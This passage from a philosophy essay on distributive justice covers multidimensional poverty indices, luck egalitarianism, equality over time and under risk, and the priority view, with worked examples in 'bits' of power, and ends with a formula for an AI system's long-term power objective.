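7. Multiply the two: H × A = 0.375.

The result is the number of deprivations among the poor as a share of all possible deprivations, or 6 out of 16. If Goran also fell short in schooling, H would stay the same, but A and the product would rise.

The poverty cutoff is a compromise between two simpler definitions: counting anyone with even one deprivation as poor, which would include Ivo, and counting only people with every deprivation, which would include only Hana. According to Alkire and colleagues, the first often covers a very large part of the population and the second almost nobody.

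The method partly fits Nussbaum's view. Even if Goran's schooling doubled, his score would stay the same, because a surplus in one dimension never makes up for a shortfall in another. But the weights make deprivations interchangeable, so Goran's score would also be 0.5 if he lacked schooling and food instead of income and sanitation. Ivo has had only one year of school, but the method doesn't count him as poor because he has enough of everything else. On Nussbaum's view, he has a claim that the method leaves out.

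### The rule behind the formula

The Alkire–Foster method is a sufficiency rule because it gives no weight to anything above the cutoffs or to anyone who isn't poor. Adding up the scores of the poor resembles the total-shortfall formula, except that it counts their shortfalls without measuring the size of each one.

The poverty cutoff also brings back some of the trouble with headcounts. Suppose there is money to give one household a proper toilet. If Hana gets it, her score falls from 1 to 0.75 and the index falls from 0.375 to about 0.31. If Goran gets it, his score falls to 0.25, he no longer counts as poor, and the index falls to 0.25. The toilet therefore lowers the index twice as much if it goes to Goran, although Hana lacks everything he lacks and more. The priority view would favor Hana. (Helping Goran also raises the average intensity from 0.75 to 1, since Hana is then the only poor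 person left.)

The index doesn't measure how deep a deprivation is. If Goran's income fell from 300 to 100, the index wouldn't change. Alkire and colleagues offer two variants that account for depth. One multiplies H × A by the average gap, where a gap is the shortfall divided by the cutoff. Goran's income gap would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The other uses squared gaps, and his would rise from 0.16 to 0.64. Both variants need data in which the size of a difference is meaningful, which a yes-or-no question about sanitation doesn't provide. Even the squared variant adds up a person's gaps separately, so the same gap counts no more for someone who has many others.

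The index also doesn't reflect inequality among the poor. Alkire and colleagues compare the four people with a second society, in which Farah again has no deprivations and the other three have two each. H is then 0.75 and A is 0.5, so the index is still 0.375, partly because it omits Ivo's single deprivation in the first society but includes both of his in the second. The second society has six deprivations instead of seven, and nobody in it has all four. Both the plain sum and the priority view would rank it higher, while a headcount would rank it lower because three people are poor instead of two.

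### The global poverty index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the University of Oxford use this method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators across health, education and standard of living, and each of these three dimensions has a weight of one third. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance weigh one sixth each, and the six standard of living indicators, such as electricity and drinking water, weigh one eighteenth each. People count as poor if their score is at least one third. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) puts the number of poor people at 1.2 billion out of 6.3 billion in 108 countries, or 18.9%. More than half of the poor are children.

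This number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase at 51.5 million people on a like-for-like basis. Some of the increase does not mean that people's lives got worse. New population estimates for 95 countries without new surveys account for 15.8 million, and differences in which indicators the surveys covered also contribute. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose, so whether poverty improved there depends on whether one uses H or the number of poor people.

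UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) shows that H × A leaves out inequality among poor people. Across all the countries, H was 18.3% and A was 48.5%, which gives an index of 0.089. Cameroon and Zambia, both with surveys from 2018, had the same index value of 0.232. A larger share of Zambia's population was poor (47.9% against 43.6%), but poverty in Cameroon was more intense and more unequal. The variance of poor people's scores was 0.026 in Cameroon and 0.015 in Zambia. UNDP publishes this variance separately from the index.

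The surveys record achieved functionings, such as whether a child goes to school, and Alkire and colleagues treat a shortfall in a valued functioning as a sign that the capability is missing too. They compare their method with one that measures freedom by counting a person's options, much as power in bits depends on counting attainable goals. Inferring capabilities from functionings seems reasonable for severe poverty, since few people choose to live without clean water. It is less reliable for someone who is thin from fasting, or for a family that could afford gas but prefers to cook with wood.

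The index also treats everyone in a household alike. A woman who never went to school isn't counted as deprived in years of schooling if her husband completed six years. The index also can't measure a loss of political voice, because it has no indicator for it.

### Disadvantages that cause others

The order in which someone gets help may matter as much as the weights. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit drew on social research and on interviews in Britain and Israel, some with people who work with the disadvantaged. They found that disadvantages tend to cluster in the same people. They also argued that some disadvantages, which they called "corrosive", cause others. A man who loses his home may then lose his job and his friends. A "fertile" functioning makes others easier to achieve. For example, an immigrant who learns the local language can more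 easily find work, talk to a doctor and get to know the neighbors.

Suppose an official can address only one of Hana's four deprivations this year. Each has the same weight, so the index gives no reason to choose one over another. But if she earns little because she is too malnourished to work, feeding her first would remove two deprivations and lower her score to 0.5, while providing a toilet first would lower it only to 0.75.

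A fertile improvement may also be available to someone better off than Hana, and choosing between them still requires a distributive rule. That rule should count the later effects as well as the immediate ones.

Showing that disadvantages cluster is easier than showing which one causes the others. Illness and unemployment may go together because ill people lose their jobs, because unemployment makes people ill, or because living in damp housing in a town without employers leads to both. An official who misjudges the cause will address the wrong disadvantage first.

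Clustering makes it easier to identify the worst off without agreeing on an index. Hana has every deprivation that Goran and Ivo have between them, so her score is the highest whatever the weights. Whether Goran or Ivo has the higher score depends on the weights, and Ivo does if schooling weighs more than income and sanitation together. Wolff and de-Shalit want governments to help people like Hana first and to break up clusters until it is no longer clear who is worst off. As a government does this, its decisions about whom to help next will depend more on the weights.

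## Luck egalitarianism and responsibility for lost options

Under equality, priority and sufficiency, what Ana is owed depends on the options she has now, not on whether she lost others in a flood or by gambling. Luck egalitarians think the cause matters, because she chose to gamble but did not choose the flood.

*Philosophical Profiles* credits Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of luck egalitarianism, with coining the name in a 1999 article. The view took shape in the 1980s, in a debate about which goods luck should not affect.

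### Brute luck and option luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the basic distinction between option luck and brute luck in 1981. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, where a person accepts a risk that he or she should have anticipated and could have declined. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. An essay in Boston Review gives the example of someone in a pedestrian crossing who is hit by a truck running a red light, and so suffers bad brute luck. A jaywalker hit by a truck suffers bad option luck, because he took a chance he didn't need to take.

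Dworkin thought that equality does not require undoing the results of option luck, provided that people started with fair shares. *Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes his reason, which is that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and both would lose a kind of life they prefer. This is a good reason to let poker winnings stand, but a weaker one to leave a roofer without help after a fall if roofing was the only work he could find. Dworkin conceded that the distinction between option luck and brute luck may be a matter of degree and hard to apply.

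Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If two neighbors can both insure their houses against floods at a fair price and only one does, the other has gambled. Nobody can insure against being born blind, so Dworkin asked how much coverage the average person would have bought without knowing who would be blind. The state would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out the benefits. This would not necessarily make people equal, because few people would pay for complete coverage against every loss. If Ana was born with a disability that leaves her at zero bits, and the average person would have bought only enough coverage to reach one bit, the state owes her one bit.

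In *An Argument for All Luck Egalitarianism*, Knight compares Stephanie, whose good choice turned out exceptionally badly, with Fiona, whose bad choice turned out much as expected. It seems harsh to give Stephanie no more help than Fiona just because both took a risk. One alternative is to treat all luck alike and hold people responsible only for the quality of their choices. Two people who make the same bet would then have a claim to the same result, which Dworkin wanted to avoid.

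### Opportunity for welfare and access to advantage

Dworkin wanted to equalize resources, including health and talent, but not to compensate people for having tastes that are expensive to satisfy. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, proposed to equalize people's chances of welfare instead. He defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences people would have after careful and well-informed thought. He rejected equal welfare as the aim because one of two people with the same prospects may devote her life to saving whales and end up with less welfare, and this would not entitle her to compensation.

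Arneson describes the proposal with a decision tree. At the start of adult life, each person faces a set of choices, each choice leads to further choices, and every path through the tree is a possible life with an expected welfare. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path has the same expected welfare, and the same is true of their second-best path and every path after that. If Dana's two best paths have expected welfare of 10 and 7, so must Emil's.

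People also differ in how well they can find and follow a good path. Some can't do the arithmetic that a pension requires, for example. Arneson therefore requires society to make up for such differences, with measures like compulsory saving for old age or guardrails at cliff edges. In a 1995 postscript, he simplified the test so that people have equal opportunity if each could expect the same lifetime welfare by being as prudent as one could reasonably ask of that person.

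In the postscript, Arneson also withdrew his earlier claim that any remaining inequality would lie within people's control. If lightning strikes Smith and misses Jones, who is standing next to her, their lives become unequal despite their equal prospects. He borrows an example from Brian Barry in which nurses in a class society secretly switch newborn babies at random. Every baby then has the same prospects at birth, but the society is still far from just. A stricter version would require equally prudent people to end up with equal welfare, but under that version a fair bet between friends would also be objectionable.

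Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed that responsibility was the right test but thought welfare was too narrow a measure. He imagined a man whose legs are paralyzed and who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. An egalitarian would give him a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is, so welfare can't be all that matters. The egalitarian would also give him medicine for the pain, although his arms work better than most people's, so resources and abilities can't be all that matters either. Cohen proposed equal access to advantage, where "advantage" includes welfare, resources and abilities. He admitted he couldn't say exactly what else it includes.

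Cohen argues that people have no claim in justice for a disadvantage they could have avoided. If they could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, others may have to pay for the effort of overcoming it, but need not compensate them for the disadvantage itself unless compensation is cheaper.

Cohen applies this to tastes too. Louis taught himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs, so Cohen thinks he should pay for them himself. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and could not help hating fishing, which is cheap. Cohen would subsidize Paul's hobby, while Dworkin would not.

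### Choices that shrink the capability set

Capability already leaves some room for choice, since someone who fasts when food is available has no complaint. Arneson accordingly counts equality of capability as a kind of equal opportunity. Cohen also sees his view as close to Sen's, but he objects that some benefits require no ability, as when a warm room is good for a baby who can't do anything with it.

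The harder cases are choices that reduce what a person can do later. In Arneson's example, Smith and Jones have equal opportunities on Monday, but Smith behaves negligently on Tuesday and has fewer from then on. Keeping their capability equal every day would require restoring Smith's options on Wednesday, and again after the next mistake, largely at Jones's expense. If equality on Monday is enough, Smith may have to live with the effects of one day's negligence for fifty years. Arneson chose the second approach, which requires only that people had equal opportunities at some time and are responsible for any later differences. The capability approach does not settle which is right, because a capability set describes the options a person has at a given time.

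### The five states with three histories

Suppose Ana freely gambled away some of her bits and would otherwise now have as many as Ben and Chloe, and that any difference between Ben and Chloe is brute luck. If Ana should bear the loss, a just distribution leaves her below the other two by exactly the number of bits she gambled away. We can measure how far each state is from this by adding those bits back to Ana's level and taking the range.

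| State | Power in bits | Ana gambled nothing away | Ana gambled 2 bits away | Ana gambled 5 bits away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 0, 5, 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If Ana gambled nothing away, her low power is due to brute luck, and luck egalitarianism favors E, or D for those who reject leveling down. If the gamble cost her five bits, B satisfies luck egalitarianism exactly, because Ben and Chloe are equal and Ana bears her own loss. The ranking switches when she is responsible for losing two and a half bits, so an official who misjudged her responsibility by one bit could pick the wrong state. A is unjust however Ana came to have nothing, because Ben has three bits and Chloe has nine.

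E is badly unjust according to the five-bit column, because Ben and Chloe have in effect lost options to Ana's bet. Cohen accepts such judgments and says that advantages can be "unjustly equal". A milder luck egalitarian could hold that chosen inequalities are permissible but not required. Then only Ben and Chloe have to be equal, which they are in both B and E, so some other value must decide between them. If that value were the plain sum, B would be better, with ten bits to E's six.

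This makes luck egalitarianism the only one of the four rules that violates anonymity as defined earlier. If Ana gambled away five bits, (0, 5, 5) is just but (5, 0, 5) is not, although both contain the same numbers.

### Roemer's procedure

Governments can't draw a decision tree for every citizen, so economists needed a version of equal opportunity they could apply to data. At first they interpreted it as giving everyone the same set of choices. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, found that approach too abstract. His procedure separates circumstances, which people are not responsible for, from effort, which they are.

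Suppose adults from two districts enroll in a job training program. North had poor schools and South had good ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide people into types, so that everyone of the same type has the same circumstances. Here the types are North and South.
2. Rank people by effort within their own type. Northerners study for two, four or six hours a week, and Southerners for five, eight or eleven.
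3. Compare people who have the same rank in different types.
4. At each rank, note the result of the type that does worse. Choose the policy with the highest average of these results.

Roemer uses ranks instead of hours because the districts affect how much people study. A Northerner who studies for six hours studies more than anyone else with the same background, and Roemer treats those six hours as equal to eleven hours in South.

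The table gives the power in bits that people would have after training under three policies. In each cell, North comes first.

| Effort rank within the district | Present policy | Extra teaching in North | Same result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 1 and 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Middle third | 2 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| Highest third | 3 and 8 | 5 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Average of the lower results | 2 | 3.67 | 3 |

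Roemer's procedure selects extra teaching. The plain sum would select the present policy, which totals 27 bits against 26 and 18 for the other two. Leximin would select the policy that gives everyone the same result, because it ranks policies by the result of the worst-off person, a Northerner who studied little. Roemer's procedure also counts that person's result, but gives just as much weight to the results of the Northerners who worked harder.

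The result depends on which circumstances define the types. If some Northerners have hearing loss and nobody records it, the procedure attributes their poor results to lack of effort. Adding circumstances reduces such mistakes but makes each type smaller, until each has only one member and ranks within it no longer indicate effort.

Whether talent counts as a circumstance can matter even more. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) recalls that around 1970 Arthur Jensen and Richard Herrnstein attributed most inequality to differences in intelligence. Anyone who believed this but thought that nobody earns their native intelligence would have to compensate for far more inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* adds that a person's effort may be inseparable from their talent. If so, even people's ranks within a type partly reflect luck.

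### Compensating for circumstances and respecting effort

The economists Walter Bossert and Marc Fleurbaey showed that two parts of luck egalitarianism can conflict. The first, full compensation, requires that people who make the same effort end up with the same amount, whatever their circumstances. The second requires that people in the same circumstances receive or pay the same transfer, however hard they work, which leaves the results of effort alone.

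Suppose that four workers from the two districts earn different amounts, and that the government can only move money between them.

| Worker | Earnings | After full compensation | After equal transfers within districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, low effort | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| North, high effort | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| South, low effort | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| South, high effort | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |

High effort adds one unit to earnings in North and three in South. Under full compensation, the two hard workers must end up with the same amount, as must the other two, so high effort must add the same amount in both districts. But if the results of effort are left alone, high effort must still add one unit in North and three in South, so no set of transfers can meet both requirements.

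The last two columns show distributions that each satisfy one principle. Under full compensation, high effort adds one unit everywhere, so the hard-working Southerner keeps only one of the three extra units her effort produced. With equal transfers, each Southerner gives up one unit and each Northerner receives one. The hard-working Southerner then has five units and the hard-working Northerner has three, although they differ only in district.

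The conflict disappears if effort adds the same amount everywhere. If high effort added two units in both districts, earnings would be 1 and 3 in North and 3 and 5 in South, and moving one unit from each Southerner to each Northerner would satisfy both principles. Whether effort adds the same amount can depend on the unit, since training that adds one bit for everyone adds more goals for those who already have more.

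Roemer's procedure puts compensation first, since it compares people only with others at the same effort rank. Someone who thinks the Southerner is entitled to what her effort produced will prefer equal transfers. But part of that came from having a good school, and it is hard to see why she should keep that part if luck is not supposed to count.

### Anderson's objections

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson suggests that recent defenses of equality embarrass egalitarians. One of her main objections is that luck egalitarians abandon the imprudent. Suppose an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On their view, his injuries are bad option luck, so the ambulance crew has no reason of justice to save him, and nobody has one to build him a ramp if he survives in a wheelchair.

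The objection also covers people who did nothing foolish. A woman who gives up paid work to care for her children, knowing that she will be poor, has made a choice, and so has a firefighter who accepts a dangerous job. If people must bear the losses from risks they choose, both must bear the losses from work that other people depend on.

Anderson also objects that luck egalitarians insult the people they do help. To be compensated for lacking talent or good looks, a person must qualify as inferior, and Anderson imagines the official letters that would tell people so. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) summarizes her further argument that people would try to get compensation by denying responsibility for their misfortunes and blaming brute luck.

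Anderson's alternative is democratic equality, which concerns how people relate to one another. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Anderson, Elizabeth. What is the Point of Equality?*, people are entitled to whatever they need to escape oppressive relationships and to the capabilities required to take part as equals. For Anderson, these include the capabilities to function as a human being, worker and citizen. People keep this entitlement throughout their lives, whatever mistakes they make. A state could still charge for risks in advance, for example by taxing cigarettes, instead of refusing to treat smokers.

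Democratic equality is a sufficiency view with a particular account of what is enough. Ana has a claim in state A even if she gambled everything away, because someone with a single assured outcome can't leave an abusive boss. Chloe's nine bits matter only if they give her power over the others. We can't tell whether Ana has enough or whether Chloe has such power from the number of bits alone, since Ana could have two bits and still have no say in how she lives.

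### Replies, floors and weighted priority

Luck egalitarians can answer that justice is not the only reason to help someone. Cohen says only that people should be as equal as possible in access to advantage, subject to other values. He allows that charity may require helping people who have no claim in justice. The ambulance crew can therefore save the driver, but Anderson would still object that an injured citizen should not have to depend on other people's pity.

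A second answer is that option luck is still luck. If a thousand equally reckless drivers make the same illegal turn and only one crashes, it seems arbitrary for that driver to bear the whole cost. A fine on every such turn could pay for the injured driver's care. This answer fits the view that all luck should be treated alike, but not Dworkin's view.

The charge of insult is strongest for traits such as plainness or lack of charm. Giving a man a free wheelchair doesn't imply that he is inferior, and Cohen would provide it because the man can't walk, without making any general judgment of his worth. The incentive to complain isn't unique to luck egalitarianism. In the Pomona College notes, a student asks whether democratic equality would also encourage people to complain that they are oppressed.

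One can also combine luck egalitarianism with a floor that applies whatever people have done, so that they bear the losses from their choices only down to that floor. A floor of one bit rules out A and B. Among the remaining states, C comes closest to leaving Ana with the results of a five-bit gamble. The floor has the same problems as any other threshold, and people may take bigger risks if they know it will protect them.

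Arneson prefers to combine responsibility with priority. In *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), his reply to Anderson, he describes the ideal luck egalitarian society as one in which inequalities in prospects come only from voluntary choice or faulty conduct. But his 1995 postscript had already suggested a rule that gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off and for those who are more deserving, without requiring equality.

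The simplest way to write this rule is to multiply each term of the prioritarian sum by a responsibility weight r, which is 1 for someone who is not at fault and lower for someone who is:

−r₁ × 2^(−ξx₁) − r₂ × 2^(−ξx₂) − r₃ × 2^(−ξx₃)

Suppose ξ = 1 and only Ana is at fault. Moving from B to C raises her from zero bits to one, which adds r/2 to the score, while the changes for Ben and Chloe together subtract 1/64. C is therefore better unless r is below 1/32. With ξ = 2, D remains better than C unless r is below about 0.39. So even a fairly severe judgment of Ana's conduct would leave her with a strong claim while she is at zero. This seems a better answer to the case of the driver than leaving him to charity.

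But choosing r is harder than choosing ξ, because a government can apply one value of ξ to everybody but has to judge each person individually to set r.

### What the rule has to know

To reach such a verdict, someone must establish which options Ana once had, what removed each of them, and whether she could have done otherwise. If she lost three bits when Chloe closed a footbridge and two when she bet her savings, only the second loss can be her responsibility. A single loss may also have several causes. If her house flooded, and she had bought it on a flood plain because she couldn't afford one elsewhere, her choice, her poverty and the rain all contributed to the loss.

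Her age when she made the choice also matters. Stanford University's *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare* points out that children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. An adult may be unable to read a contract because she chose play over schoolwork when she was eight.

Whether anyone could have done otherwise is partly a question about free will. Arneson notes that if hard determinism is true, meaning that prior causes fix every choice and nobody is responsible, then equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. Cohen accepts that egalitarians may be "up to our necks in the free will problem" but thinks they can usually treat responsibility as a matter of degree. For example, a person who had more relevant information when choosing has less cause to complain later. This is easier to apply than a yes-or-no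 test, but it still requires finding out what Ana knew when she placed her bet.

Arneson expects real agencies to be "staggeringly ignorant" of such facts. Some are impossible to collect, and people have good reason not to trust a government with the rest. He thinks rough judgments are still often possible, because it is usually clear when some people's prospects are very grim compared with others'. But grim prospects at the start of adult life are much easier to recognize than how much of a later loss is someone's own fault.

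A measure built only from present options does not show why someone lost an option. Because Heitzig and Potham's probabilities reflect actual behavior, a man who is too drunk to reach the station and a man whose station has closed can have the same low chance of catching a train. Distinguishing between them requires a record of past choices and their causes, and whoever keeps that record gains some power over the people in it.

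## Applying a rule across time and risk

The table for Ana, Ben and Chloe describes a single moment and treats everyone's level as certain. But people's options grow and shrink over the years, and officials and doctors can rarely be sure what their decisions will lead to. Anyone who adopts a distributive rule must therefore choose whether to apply it to each moment or to whole lives, and whether to apply it to people's prospects or to what they end up with.

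### Taking turns

Suppose Dana and Emil live on an island with one boat. Whoever has the boat has four bits of power, and the other has none. If they sell it and split the money, each has one bit. The table shows three ways they could spend two years.

| Arrangement | Dana's bits, year by year | Emil's bits, year by year | Two-year totals | Gap in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 8 and 0 | 4 |
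| Taking turns | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| Selling the boat | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

An egalitarian who compares whole lives has no objection to people taking turns at being better off, since their totals are equal. This was the standard view among philosophers until McKerlie challenged it in *Equality and time* (1989). According to *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017), McKerlie objected that whole-life equality ignores even the most severe inequality at a given time if it cancels out later. He suggested that egalitarians look instead at inequality between people who are alive at the same time.

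That proposal has the opposite problem. The gap is four bits every year whether Dana and Emil take turns with the boat or Dana always has it. If inequality is the sum of the yearly gaps, the two arrangements are equally bad, although Emil gets a turn in only one of them.

Another possibility is to compare people at the same stage of life. Suppose everyone has four bits until the age of 65 and two bits afterwards, because employers force people to retire. *Justice and the Elderly* points out that this policy is not automatically unfair on the "complete lives view", since everyone faces it at the same age. Comparing people at the same stage gives the same verdict, but comparing a worker of 30 with a pensioner of 70 today shows a gap of two bits. Galanis and Veneziani think that equality between corresponding stages is the right ideal, though not always the best way to judge existing inequalities.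 Comparing stages doesn't help with the boat, because Dana and Emil are the same age.

Temkin concluded that each of these views is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. Klemens Kappel took this as a reason to give up equality and give priority to the worse off instead. But prioritarians face the same choice. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) distinguishes those who give priority to people whose lives are worse as a whole, those who give it to people who are worse off when they receive the benefit, and those who do both. Suppose Ruth is suffering now but has had a better life than Jane, who is happy now. We can either relieve some of Ruth's suffering or give Jane a slightly greater benefit. Whole-life priority favors Jane, priority at the moment favors Ruth, and someone who accepts both must weigh the two.

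With ξ = 1, the priority view ranks taking turns with the boat above selling it when applied to each person's average level over the two years, but ranks selling higher when applied to each year separately. On the averages, taking turns scores 0.5 and selling scores 1.0, where lower is better. For separate years, the scores are 1.0625 a year for taking turns and 1.0 for selling.

Whole-life totals seem more appropriate for some goods than for others. Someone who earns little at 25 and a lot at 50 can borrow or catch up later. But during his year without options, Emil can't leave the island or make Dana hand over the boat when his turn comes. Veneziani similarly argues that an economy where everyone is exploited for the same length of time is not necessarily just. *Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023) considers the proposal that distributive equality concerns whole lives, while equality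 in how people relate to one another concerns particular moments. It argues that both kinds of equality concern both whole lives and particular moments. The two kinds are hard to separate when the good being distributed is power, because a person with no options is usually at somebody's mercy.

### Tossing a coin for the boat

Dana and Emil could also toss a coin, with the winner keeping the boat for good. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to criticize John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Only one of two people can have an indivisible good, and we can either give it to one of them outright or toss a fair coin. If only the results matter, the toss is no better than choosing someone outright, because the two results are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

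Parfit agrees, and gives an example in which Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless a doctor cures them. The doctor can cure only one, who will then live to 80. Parfit grants that losing a coin toss for the cure would be just as bad for Jill as the doctor simply choosing Jack, but he considers this irrelevant. A patient has good reason to prefer a treatment with a 99% chance of success to one with a 1% chance, even though the better treatment may fail.

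One difficulty is that the reason for tossing the coin seems to apply again once it has landed. If Jack wins, the doctor again has to choose between giving him the cure outright and tossing a coin, so why not toss again? The natural answer is that Jill has already had her chance, but then the ranking depends on what happened earlier as well as on the options that remain.

### Prospects against outcomes

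In Diamond's case, the good goes to one person either way. A harder choice is between tossing a coin for the boat, which gives (0, 4) or (4, 0), and selling it, which gives (1, 1) for sure. Applying a rule ex ante means applying it to each person's expected level, which is two bits if they toss and one if they sell. Applying it ex post means ranking each possible result and then averaging over the results.

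For the priority view with ξ = 1, the calculation is:

- Ex ante, tossing scores 2⁻² + 2⁻² = 0.5 and selling scores 2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹ = 1.0, so tossing is better.
- Ex post, tossing scores 2⁰ + 2⁻⁴ = 1.0625 however the coin lands, and selling scores 1.0, so selling is better, although each person expects twice as much from the toss.

The ex post verdict depends on the strength of the priority. If ξ is below about 0.88, tossing is better ex post too.

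| Rule | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Tie | Selling |
| Priority view with ξ = 1 | Tossing | Selling |
| Sufficiency by headcount, if one bit is enough | Tie | Selling |
| Plain sum | Tossing | Tossing |

Luck egalitarians would judge the result by who decided on the toss. If Dana and Emil both chose it when they could have sold the boat instead, the result is option luck and may stand. If an official tossed the coin for them, the loser has had bad brute luck.

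The difference is even larger for the five states. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe draw lots for the places in each state. In A, where the places have 0, 3 and 9 bits, each person would then expect four bits. Ex ante, with ξ = 1, A scores about 0.19 and is the best of the five. Ex post, it still scores 1.127 and is the worst, because somebody is certain to end up with no choice.

The usual argument for the ex ante approach is that an option can't be worse if everyone affected has better prospects under it. Parfit rejects this because, even when the toss gives both people better prospects than selling, it is certain to turn out worse than selling for one of them. We don't yet know which one, but that person will end up worse off than the other.

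Fleurbaey defends the ex post approach by appealing to what a better-informed person would choose. Parfit cites an essay he wrote with Alex Voorhoeve, *Decide as You Would with Full Information*. Suppose that an official accepts the priority view with ξ = 1 and could find out in advance how the coin will land. Whether it will land heads or tails, selling is better than the result of the toss (1.0 against 1.0625). The official therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and it seems perverse to choose the opposite because she lacks it. If she tosses anyway and can still sell the boat afterwards, selling will be better under the same rule once the coin has landed.

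This is a strong argument when the results differ in quality. It is less convincing against Diamond, because someone who knew how the coin would land could no longer use it to give both people a chance. An official with full information would be indifferent between giving the boat to Dana and giving it to Emil, but that doesn't show whether a toss would be fairer. Parfit says that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves defend giving some weight to people's prospects as well as to outcomes.

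### One person's risk and conflicts between people

An ex post prioritarian would be just as cautious if Dana were alone on the island. Suppose she can have either one bit for sure or a coin flip between zero and four bits. With ξ = 1, the sure option scores 0.5 and the gamble scores (1 + 1/16)/2 ≈ 0.53, where lower is better. The priority view therefore favors the sure bit, even though the gamble would give her two bits on average and affect nobody else.

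Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, regard this as a serious fault. They accept that we should give priority to the worse off when people's interests conflict. But when only one person's interests are at stake, they think it reasonable to maximize that person's expected well-being. If the gamble goes badly, we can tell Dana that she had an equal chance of a larger gain, but we can't say this to someone who lost so that someone else could gain. They conclude that the priority view ignores the difference between one life that may go well or badly and two separate lives.

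Parfit's life-expectancy example, which he uses to answer them, shows how complete this oversight is. A doctor can treat Jack and Jill cautiously, in which case both will live to 70, or choose one of two riskier alternatives.

| Treatment | Equally likely results | Jack's life expectancy | Jill's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Both live to 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Jack bears the risk and may gain | Jack lives to 60 or 90, Jill to 70 | 75 | 70 |
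| Jack bears the risk and Jill may gain | Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack to 70 and Jill to 90 | 65 | 80 |

Under either risky treatment, one person lives to 70 and the other has an equal chance of living to 60 or 90. An ex post sum therefore gives both treatments the same score, whatever function g it uses. So does any other rule based only on outcomes, without regard to who gets which, so the objection also applies to ex post egalitarians. But many people would accept the risk for Jack if he might gain from it, and refuse it if only Jill might gain.

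One of Parfit's two main replies is that the objectors can't consistently appeal to a person's own prospects. Imagine that Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or at level 80. We can plan either to raise him to 20 if he is at 10 or to raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Considering Tom alone, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would favor the second plan, because a gain of 11 is more than a gain of 10. Now add Ted, who is at 80 if Tom is at 10 and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Otsuka agrees that we should then help whoever is at 10, even though this gives both men worse prospects. But Tom's own situation is the same in both cases. If telling Tom that he had a good chance of gaining more doesn't answer his complaint about being left at 10 when Ted is there, Parfit can't see why it would when Ted isn't.

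His other reply is to change the priority view. Prioritarians can hold that benefits matter more the worse off people are or "expectably are", so that prospects count as well as outcomes. In the last row of the table, Jack has a life expectancy of only 65, which counts against letting him bear the risk for Jill's sake. In the row above, nobody's is below 70. Prioritarians can therefore accept one risk and reject the other without comparing Jack with Jill. The revised view also supports tossing a coin when only one of them can be cured.

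The amended view fits our judgments better, but it is no longer a single sum of g(x). It requires a weight for prospects as well as a value for ξ, and Parfit only partly explains how to set that weight. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) concedes less and argues that giving priority to the worse off is itself a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. The priority view may still overlook the unity of each person's life, but that isn't a straightforward objection to it as a view about distributive justice.

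It also seems more reasonable to be cautious on someone else's behalf than about one's own risks. In another of Parfit's cases, doctors must treat Dick while he is unconscious, without knowing how severe his disability will be. Parfit thinks they should choose the treatment that helps if the disability is severe, even if another would give Dick a slightly greater expected benefit. If Dick wakes up and prefers the other treatment, they should respect his choice. Similarly, if Dana asked for the gamble, a prioritarian could let her have it.

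### The order of steps in the power objective

Researchers who build a distributive rule into an AI system have to settle these questions in a formula. Heitzig and Potham do so in three steps:

1. Across people: at each moment, combine everyone's bits into present aggregate power P, the negative base-2 logarithm of the exponential priority sum.
2. Over time: add up 2^(−ηP) for all present and future moments, multiplying each term by a discount factor γ (below 1) once for every step into the future.
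3. Over uncertainty: raise this sum to the power ρ, average it over all possible futures, and take the negative base-2 logarithm.

The result is long-term power:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ],

where E stands for the average over possible futures. Larger values of L are better.

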